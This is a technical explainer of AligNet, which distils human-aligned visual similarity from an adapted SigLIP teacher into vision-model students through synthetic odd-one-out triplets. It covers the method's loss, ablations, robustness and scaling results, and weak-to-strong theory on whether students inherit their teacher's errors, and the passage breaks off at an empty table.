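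A soft label is much more informative than one person's answer. The logarithm of the ratio between two of its probabilities gives the difference between the two similarities. Here, $\log(0.665/0.245) \approx 1$, which is the difference between 2 and 1. About 90 people would have to judge the same triplet to estimate the probability of 0.67 with a standard error of five percentage points. However, the soft label is precise only about the teacher's similarities, so any error in the teacher's similarities for lizards carries over to the label.

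Human labels on this scale would be expensive. Participants in Levels received £7.70 for a session of 330 trials that took about 45 minutes. At that rate, one answer for each of the ten million triplets would cost about £233,000 and take nearly 23,000 hours. Collecting 90 answers for each would cost about £21 million.

### Training the student

The student computes its own vector for each photograph and takes dot products in the same way. For image-and-text models, the vector is the output of the image encoder. For the others, it is the summary vector just before the final classification layer. The loss compares the teacher's probabilities $p$ with the student's probabilities $q$:

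$$L_{\text{AligNet}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{\text{pairs}} p_s\log\frac{p_s}{q_s}, \qquad p_s = \text{softmax}(S'_s/1), \quad q_s = \text{softmax}(S^\dagger_s/100)$$

$B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $S'_s$ holds the teacher's three similarities for triplet $s$, and $S^\dagger_s$ holds the student's. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uncertainty distillation also uses. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

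The table shows the loss for four possible students on the example triplet, for which the teacher's probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The pairs are in the order lizard and fish, lizard and fern, fish and fern.

| Student's similarities | Student's probabilities | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 200, 100, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 |
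| 0, 100, 200 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.15 |

A student that assigns all three pairs the same similarity has a loss of about 0.27 nats. A student with the same similarities as the teacher has a barely lower loss, because dividing by the temperature of 100 nearly eliminates the differences between them. To match the teacher's confidence, the student's similarities must be 100 times as far apart as the teacher's.

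Muttenthaler and colleagues chose a temperature of 100 after trying several values. It probably compensates for the larger scale of the students' vectors. If the 768 numbers in a ViT-B's vector each have a typical size of 1, the vector's dot product with itself is around 768. Differences of 50 or 100 between similarities would then be common, and at a temperature of 1 the student would assign nearly all the probability to one answer in every judgement before training began.

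Training changes each similarity in proportion to $(p - q)/100$. For the student in the first row, this pushes lizard and fish together (the teacher's 0.67 is well above the student's 0.33), fish and fern apart, and lizard and fern slightly apart. The push stops once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the target were a single human answer, training would keep pushing the student towards certainty.

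The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so the student doesn't have to copy the teacher's vectors. A student with 768 numbers per photograph can learn from a teacher with 1,152, and rotating all the student's vectors together wouldn't change the loss.

The full objective adds a penalty on distance from the starting weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{AligNet}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$$

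Here $\theta$ is the set of all the student's parameters and $\theta_0$ is their values before fine-tuning. The penalty pulls the parameters towards $\theta_0$, much as the adapter's penalty pulls its matrix towards a scaled identity. Ordinary weight decay would pull them towards zero and gradually erase what the student learned in pretraining. Strong regularisation did not stop the overfitting in direct training on THINGS, so the penalty is unlikely to explain AligNet's success by itself.

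Lampinen and Greff (2025) say in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that the diversity of the images makes it safe to train the whole student. A ViT-B has only about 67 parameters for each ImageNet photograph. But diversity is probably not the whole explanation, because the students did well even with about 13,000 photographs.

The students include supervised ViTs in three sizes, DINOv1, DINOv2, CapPa, CLIP, SigLIP and the teacher's own network. Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained a ViT-B from random starting weights, using the Adam optimiser, a peak learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 1,024 triplets and a student temperature of 1,000. That run lasted a million steps, or about 100 passes through the ten million triplets. The training code, synthetic triplets and trained students are all public, so other researchers can change one stage and keep the rest.

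### What the teacher adds to the human data

The teacher computes every synthetic label from its fixed parameters, so even ten million labels or more contain no more information about people than the adapter has already learned from THINGS. The labels also contain a great deal of information from SigLIP, which learned from images and text on the web.

Some AligNet triplets compare closely related things, such as two warblers and a robin. The label for that triplet depends mainly on how SigLIP already arranged these birds, and the adapter's penalty helps to preserve that arrangement. The student is therefore trained on fine distinctions as well as the coarse order.

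Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised that most students' agreement with people also improved on fine-grained triplets, since the human data are mostly coarse. They suggest that combining the coarse structure in the human data with SigLIP's fine structure gives a closer match to human similarity at every level than either does alone.

The teacher also predicts judgements about objects that no participant judged. Its adapter gives a feature the same weight in every photograph, so if a certain combination of features separated animals from tools in THINGS, the adapter will also use it to place an unfamiliar animal. This works as long as SigLIP represents the new animal with the same features. If SigLIP represents the animal mainly by its leafy background, the adapter cannot correct this, and the student will learn from the mistaken label as if it were correct.

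### How the student's map changes

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the change by comparing the distances between pairs of ImageNet photographs before and after fine-tuning. Distances tend to grow during training, so they expressed each change in standard deviations from the average change. A negative value means that two photographs moved closer together relative to other pairs, though the distance between them may still have grown. The table shows the averages from their regression for three students, with examples of each kind of pair from Lampinen and Greff.

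| Pair of photographs | SigLIP ViT-B | DINOv1 ViT-B | ViT-B (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same narrow class (two golden retrievers) | −2.25 | −2.19 | −1.73 |
| Same everyday category (golden retriever and poodle) | −1.99 | −1.89 | −1.51 |
| Same broad category (poodle and owl) | −0.62 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| Different broad categories (owl and truck) | +0.47 | +0.41 | +0.40 |

The changes follow the levels of the category hierarchy in every column. In the supervised ViT-B, lizards move away from the plants and fruits that share their colours and textures, and towards other animals. DINOv2 was closest to human judgements before fine-tuning and changes less. Its values range from −1.11 within the same narrow class to +0.29 between different broad categories.

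Muttenthaler and colleagues say that the effect is stronger in models that started with poorer representations. DINOv2 fits this pattern, but the supervised ViT-B had the worst starting score of the four on THINGS and still shows a smaller range of changes than SigLIP or DINOv1. The changes are measured in units of each model's own spread, so comparisons between models are only approximate.

Living things also moved closer to one another and away from non-living things. Non-living things moved closer together too, but less so, possibly because the group is so varied. It includes both furniture and musical instruments.

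The loss acts only on the student's final vectors, but fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers of ViT-B in the same direction, with larger changes in layers closer to the output. This may be why the supervised ViT-B gains much more from AligNet than from a linear adapter of its own.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* describes this as hierarchical structure that transfers without explicit hierarchical training. No label names a category or identifies dogs as animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that the procedure still favours a hierarchy, because two of the three photographs in each triplet come from one cluster and the soft labels encode how the teacher relates them to the third. The student learns the hierarchy because it is the simplest way to satisfy many such comparisons. The adapter also matters, since students of an unadapted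 SigLIP did not show the same pattern.

After fine-tuning, the 5 to 15 directions in which the student's representations of the photographs vary most also account for a larger share of the total variation. Broad categories take up more of the representation, which leaves relatively less of it for distinctions within them. Anyone who needs the student for very fine classification should therefore test it directly on that task and not rely on the odd-one-out scores.

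### Do different models become alike?

Before fine-tuning, networks with different training objectives arranged the same photographs quite differently, and the supervised classifiers were especially unlike the rest. Afterwards, their arrangements were much more similar, which Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute to all the students moving towards the human hierarchy. The gap between the best and worst student on THINGS shrank from about 16 points to 3.

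All the students learned from the same teacher, though, so they would probably have become more alike even if its judgements had been nothing like people's. A better test is whether the students also become more like models that were not trained on the teacher's labels.

Mahner and colleagues ran this test on nine AligNet models, measuring how closely each model's 50 dimensions matched those of 162 reference models. The scores are corrected for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated dimensions, and 1 means that the same dimensions appear in all the reference models. Eight of the nine models scored higher after AligNet training. The average rose from 0.203 to 0.258, with a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.100 for the increase.

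The increase is modest, and uncertain because it is based on nine models. But it means the students moved towards an organisation that many other vision models partly share, as well as towards one another. On the same 50 dimensions, odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS rose from 48.0% to 57.9%.

The students also became better at predicting how neurons in two macaques responded to photographs of objects. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses rose from 0.352 to 0.404. This result is the most independent of the three, because neither the teacher nor the students had learned from brain data.

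Mahner and colleagues conclude that aligning a model with human behaviour can make its dimensions more universal. However, their comparison doesn't include students taught on the same photographs by a SigLIP that hadn't been adapted to human judgements. Without that comparison, some or all of the increase could come from SigLIP itself.

### Adding context and prompts

AligNet's similarities, like those of an ordinary linear adapter, ignore context. Two studies from 2026 relax this restriction in different ways.

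In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, an ordinary adapter improved the human-aligned versions of three networks by at most 2.4 points, while one that depends on a context image added about 9 points more. This suggests that the aligned models were already close to the limit of a fixed linear similarity measure on this task, and that they mainly lacked context. A context-dependent teacher could label triplets much as AligNet's does, but each triplet would need a context image, and the students would need a way to use it.

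*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* instead specifies the context in words. Its training data are also a large synthetic set of odd-one-out judgements, but each judgement concerns a stated aspect of the images, such as lighting, pose or background. The same triplet can therefore have several correct answers. For example, a photograph of a dog at sunset may belong with another dog when the prompt concerns the subject, and with a sunlit canoe when it concerns the lighting. A smaller, separate dataset tests whether the trained measure can evaluate the output of image-processing and graphics methods absent from its training data.

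## How much of the student's gain comes from the human judgements?

On THINGS, about two thirds of the average student's gain disappears if SigLIP labels the synthetic triplets without its human-fitted adapter, but in one-shot classification most of the gain remains. A student therefore learns from the triplets both how people group objects, which depends on the human judgements, and much of the information about images that SigLIP's representations contained before the adapter was fitted.

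Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the contribution of the human judgements with a second set of synthetic triplets, UnAligNet. They clustered and labelled the ImageNet photographs using SigLIP's original vectors and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. Training on UnAligNet is plain distillation from SigLIP, with no human similarity judgements at any stage.

### Four versions of each model

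The AligNet supplement compares four versions of each student: the original network, the frozen network with its own linear adapter fitted to THINGS, the network fine-tuned on UnAligNet, and the network fine-tuned on AligNet. The table gives their odd-one-out accuracies on THINGS, in percent.

| Model | Original | Linear adapter | UnAligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 39.28 | 50.01 | 49.97 | 59.44 |
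| ViT-B (supervised) | 34.92 | 45.47 | 47.47 | 60.45 |
| ViT-L (supervised) | 34.84 | 44.40 | 49.30 | 60.75 |
| CapPa ViT-B | 40.58 | 61.04 | 46.97 | 62.11 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 46.75 | 56.80 | 47.91 | 60.56 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 51.24 | 60.51 | 49.49 | 62.13 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 43.20 | 61.53 | 46.44 | 62.54 |

Every AligNet student scores between 59% and 63%, compared with below 50% for every UnAligNet student. Adapting the teacher to human judgements adds between 9.5 points (ViT-S) and 16.1 points (SigLIP ViT-B) to a student's score.

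Plain distillation from a strong image model can raise or lower a student's agreement with people, depending on where the student starts. It raises the three supervised ViTs by 11 to 14 points because the teacher, an unadapted SigLIP So400m, agrees with people more often (44.24%) than those ViTs do. DINOv2 starts at 51.24% and loses almost two points. On the coarse-grained triplets in Levels it falls further, from 57.38% to 49.37%, close to the teacher's 50.24%.

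The results are similar for photographs that people arranged on a screen. On the set of 118 images, ViT-B's rank correlation with human similarity is 0.056 in the original network, 0.444 after UnAligNet and 0.748 after AligNet. For SigLIP ViT-B, the three values are 0.277, 0.366 and 0.751. Neither the teacher's adapter nor the students were trained on these judgements, so the human data also helps on photographs outside THINGS.

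The human data affect AligNet through the adapter, which changes both the clusters used to choose triplets and the triplets' labels. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributes, but the labels probably matter more. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that choosing triplets by ImageNet class, which doesn't involve the adapter, worked as well as using the adapted clusters, at least as measured by the students' one-shot accuracy.

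### When is it worth changing the whole network?

A student's own linear adapter learns from the same human answers as AligNet's teacher. Full AligNet fine-tuning helps most where this adapter fails. On THINGS, it adds only about one point to the adapter's score for SigLIP ViT-B and CapPa, 1.6 for DINOv2 and 3.8 for DINOv1, but 9.4 for ViT-S, 15.0 for ViT-B and 16.4 for ViT-L.

For ViT-B and ViT-L, even plain distillation beats the adapter. A ViT-B trained only on SigLIP's labels scores 47.47%, two points more than a frozen ViT-B with an adapter fitted to millions of human answers. The adapter was fitted to the right data about people, but the frozen network's output contained too little information for it to use.

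AligNet may do so much better here for two reasons. Fine-tuning can change the inner layers, which lets the network compute features that its output lacked. The synthetic triplets also contain knowledge from SigLIP that the adapter never received. One could separate these effects by fitting a linear adapter for the frozen ViT-B to the ten million synthetic triplets. More data alone would probably not help the adapter much, since *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* used far more training photographs and a supervised ViT's ordinary adapter still stayed at about 46%.

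If only broad categories matter, an adapter on a model like SigLIP works nearly as well as AligNet. On coarse-grained Levels triplets, SigLIP ViT-B scores 68.17% with its adapter and 68.47% after AligNet, while CapPa scores slightly higher with the adapter than after AligNet. AligNet has a clearer advantage on fine-grained triplets, where it beats the adapter by 3.2 points for SigLIP ViT-B, 6.5 for DINOv2 and 7.1 for CapPa.

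The adapter lowered accuracy on fine-grained triplets by 1.4 to 7.9 points for five of the seven models, even though its penalty is meant to preserve fine structure. No AligNet student scored lower than its original network on these triplets.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

The seven students' average gain can also be split into two steps using the supplement's scores, first from the original network to the UnAligNet student and then from the UnAligNet student to the AligNet student. The gains are in percentage points.

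| Test | Gain from plain distillation | Further gain from adapting the teacher | Share due to adapting the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66% |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 10.3 | 12.7 | 55% |
| Levels, fine-grained | 5.9 | 3.1 | 35% |
| Levels, class-boundary | 4.7 | 2.3 | 33% |

The human judgements contribute most on tests of broad categories, which THINGS mainly covers. On fine-grained triplets, most of the gain comes from SigLIP itself, and adding the human data raises ViT-S's accuracy only from 58.80% (UnAligNet) to 58.93% (AligNet). For DINOv1, however, plain distillation lowers fine-grained accuracy from 62.92% to 59.76%, and adapting the teacher brings it back to 62.92%.

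The similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected within single categories, such as animals or furniture, are another test of fine structure. For ViT-B, the average correlation with these ratings rises from 0.234 to 0.421 after fine-tuning on UnAligNet and to 0.449 after fine-tuning on AligNet. The correlation improves for animals and automobiles, but the four versions barely differ for fruits, furniture and vegetables.

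Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. That can't be the full explanation, because UnAligNet doesn't use THINGS and accounts for most of ViT-B's improvement. SigLIP may also represent some of these categories better than others, or the choice of photographs in ImageNet may be uneven across them.

Human data also make the students' uncertainty correlate more strongly with people's response times. In the supplement's analysis, AligNet training raises this correlation to nearly 0.4 on coarse-grained triplets and about 0.5 on class-boundary ones. UnAligNet gives a weaker correlation than AligNet for every student and every kind of triplet, and for DINOv2 it lowers the correlation below the original network's.

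### What students learn from an unadapted teacher

In ViT-B's representations, UnAligNet moves photographs from the same narrow class apart by 1.78 standard deviations relative to other pairs, and those from the same everyday category by 1.45. AligNet moves both kinds of pair closer together. The pairs on which the two students disagree most suggest that UnAligNet separates photographs of the same thing, such as red pandas or golf carts, when they differ in colour, sharpness or style, while AligNet groups them by what they show.

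Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this with 49 people. Within each ImageNet class, they found the pair of photographs that the AligNet student represented as much more similar than the UnAligNet student did, and the pair for which the reverse was true. They kept the 100 pairs with the largest disagreements in each direction. Participants rated how similar the photographs in each pair were in content, from 1 to 5, and were told to ignore superficial visual features.

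Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet represented as more similar. The ratings correlated at 0.641 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.122 with UnAligNet's, which is not clearly different from zero. These figures apply only to extreme disagreements between the two students, so they exaggerate the typical difference. The instructions also favoured content over appearance, whereas participants in Levels could use either. Still, the result is good evidence that the human data affect how the student represents photographs within a class, even though THINGS has no two photographs of the same kind of object.

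### One-shot accuracy comes mostly from SigLIP

In the *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the students became more useful for ordinary image classification, using one-shot tests on ten datasets that include bird species, flowers, scenes and land use seen from above. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One of the largest gains was a 2.7-fold increase for DINOv2 on pet breeds, and the eight decreases were small.

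Students trained on UnAligNet improved nearly as much as those trained on AligNet. Across 11 datasets, the AligNet student scored slightly higher than the UnAligNet student in most comparisons. This advantage was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but much smaller than the AligNet students' advantage over the original networks.

The UnAligNet comparison indicates that distillation from SigLIP accounts for most of the one-shot improvement, and that human alignment adds a small but fairly consistent benefit. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the *Nature* paper, which presents the one-shot results as evidence that human-aligned representations help models generalise from little data.

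DINOv1 and the supervised ViT-B had already learned from ImageNet in pretraining, and both still improved on one-shot ImageNet classification, so familiarity with ImageNet doesn't explain the gains. The new information must come from the labels. SigLIP So400m unsurprisingly provides information these networks lacked, since it is several times larger than a ViT-B and learned from a much larger collection of images and text.

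The student's own pretraining matters too. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a ViT-B from random starting weights on the synthetic triplets, and it performed worse than the fine-tuned students. Training on the triplets works well for reorganising representations a network has already learned, but it is a poor substitute for pretraining.

### Robustness

AligNet improved every student on all four BREEDS tests, which use unseen subclasses. The supervised ViT-B more than doubled its accuracy on one of them, Entity-13. A better order among broad categories should help on such tests, because an unfamiliar animal is easier to classify when the representations of all animals lie close together.

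On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people recognise but models tend to misclassify, every student improved, by up to 9.5 points. The *Nature* paper describes the gains in robustness as comparable to those from methods designed to improve it.

The supplement covers more ways in which test images can differ from ImageNet's training photographs:

| Test set | Average change in accuracy (points) |
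|---|---|
| ImageNet with corrected labels | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that models find hard | +5.6 |
| ImageNet-C, blur, noise and other corruptions | +1.8 |
| ImageNet-R, drawings, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 |

The SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images and artistic renditions. Muttenthaler and colleagues interpret this as a limit of the method. AligNet gives a model clearer concepts, but that doesn't help much when the difficulty is a blurred picture or an unusual artistic style.

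All these figures compare AligNet students with their original networks, so they combine the effects of the human data and distillation from SigLIP. The human judgements could well account for a larger share of the gain in robustness than in one-shot accuracy, because the BREEDS tests depend more on broad categories, where those judgements contribute most.

### How much synthetic data does a student need?

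Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the number of triplets over four orders of magnitude and measured average one-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose with more triplets at first, then levelled off. About 100,000 triplets gave most of the benefit of ten million. Since 100,000 triplets can include at most 300,000 different photographs, the student can get most of the benefit from less than a quarter of ImageNet.

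The number of photographs mattered less. Muttenthaler and colleagues varied it over three orders of magnitude and found that one-shot accuracy rose only slightly as it increased. If the largest set was all of ImageNet, the smallest had about 1,300 photographs, fewer than THINGS. However, when they compare these results with THINGS, they claim only that most of the benefit remains when the number of photographs is cut by up to two orders of magnitude. That would leave about 13,000, which is the safer figure.

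These tests measured only one-shot accuracy, the part of the gain that depends least on human data. A student might learn SigLIP's general knowledge from 13,000 photographs but need many more to learn how people group objects. Testing the same students on Levels would show whether their agreement with people plateaus as early as their one-shot accuracy.

The choice of triplets had a clearer effect, since random triplets gave consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy than triplets with two photographs from the same cluster.

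Larger students also benefited more. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the three supervised ViTs on 10-shot classification, which provides ten labelled images per class:

| Student | Parameters | Average 10-shot gain (points) | THINGS accuracy after AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22 million | 2.4 | 59.44% |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 6.3 | 60.45% |
| ViT-L | 305 million | 8.3 | 60.75% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more room to absorb the high-level information in the labels. If the number of parameters itself caused overfitting, one would expect the largest student to gain least, not most. Three networks of one design are limited evidence, but they suggest that high capacity carries much less risk of overfitting with synthetic labels than direct training on THINGS would lead one to expect.

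### What removes the overfitting?

The scaling tests make it less likely that AligNet avoids overfitting simply because it has too many photographs to memorise. The researchers cut the photographs to 13,000. If they kept ten million triplets, each photograph appeared about 2,300 times, so the student had plenty of opportunity to memorise the photograph's position.

AligNet differs from direct training on THINGS in several other ways:

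| Difference | Direct training on THINGS | AligNet | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of photographs | 1,854 | 1.28 million | about 13,000 keep most of the one-shot gain |
| Choice of triplets | random | two photographs from one cluster | random triplets do clearly worse |
| Labels | one person's choice | a probability for each answer | no separate test reported |
| Source of knowledge | people | people and SigLIP | SigLIP alone gives most of the one-shot gain |

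Soft labels could matter a great deal. Each soft label is about as precise as 90 human answers, so 100,000 of them are about as precise as nine million answers, nearly twice the 4.7 million in THINGS. This makes it less surprising that 100,000 synthetic triplets are enough when the human answers in THINGS are not.

The synthetic labels are also consistent with one another, because they all come from a single set of vectors. Extra capacity is therefore useful, since a student that fits every label exactly has reproduced the teacher's similarities for those photographs. This fits the finding that larger students gained more. Extra capacity is harmful when a student trains on the answers in THINGS, because fitting every answer exactly also means learning the accidental choices of thousands of individual people.

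With linear adapters, replacing single answers with soft labels made little difference to accuracy. An adapter can only make changes that affect many photographs at once, so it already averages out much of the noise. A network with 87 million trainable parameters has far more capacity to fit individual answers, so soft labels may help it more.

AligNet students also learn from SigLIP, a larger and better-trained network, while directly trained models learn only from the answers in THINGS, so higher one-shot accuracy after AligNet is not by itself evidence of less overfitting. Nearly all the directly trained models fell below their original accuracy, which is stronger evidence that they overfitted. But SigLIP's labels may have protected the AligNet students from a similar drop by reinforcing fine distinctions that they would otherwise have forgotten.

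The most useful missing experiment would fine-tune a whole student model on the adapted teacher's labels for only the 1,854 THINGS photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report this experiment, and nobody else appears to have published it. It would replace noisy human choices with soft labels without changing the number of photographs. It could also use the same random triplets that people judged, to keep the selection of triplets constant.

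A second run could use probabilities from VICE, which learned only from the human answers. If students did well with both kinds of label, noise in individual answers would be the main cause of the failure. If they did well only with the teacher's labels, SigLIP's knowledge would be more likely to have protected them. If both runs failed, the main possible causes would still be the small number of photographs and the random choice of triplets, and repeating the runs with triplets chosen from clusters could help to distinguish between them. All of these students would need testing on objects left out of training and on one-shot classification.

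## Does the student inherit the teacher's errors?

A student tends to learn its teacher's consistent mistakes but can avoid the inconsistent ones. AligNet's students agree with people better than their teacher does on several tests, so they don't simply copy it. But most of these tests score models against human judgements, so a mistake the teacher shares with the human judges counts as correct.

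### Where the teacher's errors come from

AligNet's teacher, SigLIP So400m with a linear adapter, matches 61.70% of human answers on THINGS, five percentage points below the ceiling. Its errors have four possible sources.

Some of the teacher's errors come from the people who gave the answers. VICE pools thousands of answers about each object, which averages out most of the random disagreement between people. A bias that most of them share remains, because additional answers mostly repeat it.

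The adapter adds errors because it fits the human answers imperfectly. VICE, which supplies the adapter's training labels, scores about 64% on THINGS. The adapter loses roughly two points of that accuracy because it uses a single matrix to reproduce those labels from SigLIP's features.

SigLIP also has its own biases, and the adapter leaves most of its fine distinctions unchanged. On fine-grained Levels triplets, it raises SigLIP So400m's accuracy only from 57.27% to 58.86%, so most of the errors there were probably present before any human data was used.

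Finally, the teacher has to extrapolate to objects that nobody judged, and its soft labels don't show when it is doing so. VICE estimates the uncertainty in each object's coordinates, but the adapter learns only from the averaged probabilities. The labels can therefore be just as confident for an unfamiliar insect as for a dog. For ImageNet photographs the extrapolation seems good on the whole, since the teacher scores 68.03% on coarse-grained Levels triplets, none of which come from THINGS.

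### Two teachers that are wrong equally often

Suppose two teachers each give the wrong answer on 15% of triplets. The random-error teacher has a 15% chance of being wrong on any triplet, and the two wrong answers are equally likely. The reptile-error teacher is wrong only on the 15% of triplets that show a reptile, another animal and a plant, where it always pairs the reptile with the plant.

A student of the random-error teacher sees many triplets like lizard, fish and fern. About 85% of the labels make the fern the odd one out, 7.5% the fish and 7.5% the lizard. If nothing about a triplet shows whether its label is wrong, the student minimises its loss by predicting these proportions for every such triplet. The teacher's errors lower the student's confidence, but its most likely answer is still right every time, so it scores 100% even though its teacher scores 85%.

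The reptile-error teacher labels the fish as the odd one out every time. Placing reptiles among the plants fits all these labels, so a student trained on them learns to do this and scores 85%, like its teacher. Ten times as many triplets would not help, because they would all support the same wrong rule.

Random errors cancel quickly as labels accumulate. An average ImageNet photograph appears in about 23 AligNet triplets. If all 23 tested the same relation, and each label had an independent 15% chance of being wrong, only about one photograph in 29,000 would have most of its labels wrong.

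AligNet's errors aren't independent in this way, though. The teacher computes every label from one fixed vector per photograph, so misplacing one lizard photograph can affect the labels of all 23 of its triplets. Errors then have to cancel across photographs. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per class. If the teacher misplaces each lizard in a different direction, a student that keeps similar photographs together will put the group in roughly the right place. But if the teacher places all the lizards too close to the ferns, nothing in the labels counteracts the error.

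Cancelling also depends on the student not memorising individual labels, as probably happened in direct training on THINGS.

### When can a student correct its teacher?

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a guarantee for self-training, in which one classifier labels new data and a fresh classifier learns from those labels. The proof assumes a property called expansion. For any sufficiently small set $V$ of inputs from class $i$,

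$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

where $P_i$ is a set's share of the class and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is its neighbourhood, which contains the inputs that small changes or standard image alterations connect to $V$. With $c = 6$, a set that makes up 2% of the class has a neighbourhood of at least 12%.

The training objective rewards agreement with the teacher's labels and penalises different answers for neighbouring inputs. A consistent student that copies a mislabelled patch must therefore also mislabel the patch's neighbours, most of which have correct labels. It would match the teacher on a few inputs and contradict it on many more, so giving the right answer costs less. The resulting bound is

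$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ limits the share of inputs that lie so close to another class that a small change would cross the boundary. If the teacher mislabels 15% of every class, $c$ is 6 and $\mu$ is 0.5%, the student's error is at most 7.2%.

The theorem requires $c$ to be above 3 and the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class. A classifier that mislabels every reptile fails the second condition, however accurate it is on other classes, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to its student.

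Expansion is hard to check because it concerns all possible images, not just a training set. Wei and colleagues looked for it with an image generator. By searching the images the generator could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a set of 100,000 were much further away.

The theorem explains how a student can correct its teacher's errors, but it doesn't guarantee this for AligNet, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. AligNet has no penalty for inconsistent answers, and it learns similarities instead of classes. Its teacher also differs from the majority answer on 41% of fine-grained triplets, although much of that reflects disagreement among people.

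*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assumes less about the student, only that it gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. The paper also points out that a teacher model always gives the same input the same label, so its errors are not noise in the usual sense. In this account, a student corrects its teacher when fitting the teacher's mistakes would force it to make additional errors.

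In one example, the teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes, by giving weight to those two words. A linear classifier on top of a pretrained language representation does better than the rule, even on reviews that contain neither word.

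By this reasoning, the risk of inheriting an error depends on how easily the student's representation can reproduce it. The supervised ViT-B initially placed lizards close to plants, so it could copy a teacher with the same fault with almost no change to its representation. The SigLIP ViT-B student was trained in the same way as the teacher, on the same collection of captioned images, and probably resembles it more than DINOv1 does.

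### How much correction to expect

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) made this question prominent by fine-tuning strong language models on labels from weaker ones. It measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between the teacher's score and the score the same strong model gets when it learns from correct labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% of that gap when learning to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

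The students also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy against the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. No example had been repeated by then, so the student was overfitting to the teacher's errors rather than to particular examples. Larger students still copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

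Unlike the strong models in the 2023 experiments, most of AligNet's students are smaller than their teacher. They can still avoid learning the teacher's mistakes if their own pretraining makes those mistakes hard to fit, but they have less knowledge to draw on than the strong models did.

Later theory supports the warning about long training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear network that learns from a linear one. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early, but further training can undo some of this. The student overfits when data is scarce, and whether this does any harm depends on the amount of data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that are consistent with this warning, and adds that the teacher's confidence needs to match its accuracy.

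Disagreement between student and teacher can be a sign that the student has improved on the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the expected difference in their errors to how far their predictions differ. They find improvement more likely when the student approximates an average over plausible teachers rather than the particular teacher that labelled its data. Averaging removes the quirks of one teacher but keeps any error that all of them would make. If every plausible AligNet teacher is a SigLIP model fitted to THINGS, the average keeps SigLIP's blind spots.

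In the best case, the student can be much more accurate than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simplified two-layer networks and finds conditions in which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error quarters the student's. In other conditions, the gain is smaller or absent.

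The results on mismatched data are less encouraging for AligNet. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers features that are misleading in some groups of data, as a leafy background might be for lizards. If the groups have the same proportions in both models' training data, and there is plenty of unlabelled data, the student's error terms don't exceed the teacher's. AligNet's adapter learned from one photograph of each of 1,854 objects. Its students learned from ImageNet, which has many dogs and birds, so the proportions don't match.

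*Trust Functions* (2026) cites evidence that a teacher's confident mistakes can completely destabilise a student's learning when the data change. It proposes using the teacher's internal representations to predict which labels can be trusted. AligNet gives all ten million labels equal weight, so a label for an unfamiliar insect counts as much as one for a dog.

### Did AligNet's students correct their teacher?

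The AligNet supplement gives scores for the teacher and seven students on the same tests. It also gives scores for SigLIP So400m without its adapter and for the seven UnAligNet students, which learned from that version. The table shows percentage accuracy for THINGS and Levels, and rank correlations for two sets of photographs that people arranged on a screen.

| Test | Adapted teacher | Its students | Students ahead | Unadapted teacher | Its students | Students ahead |
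|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
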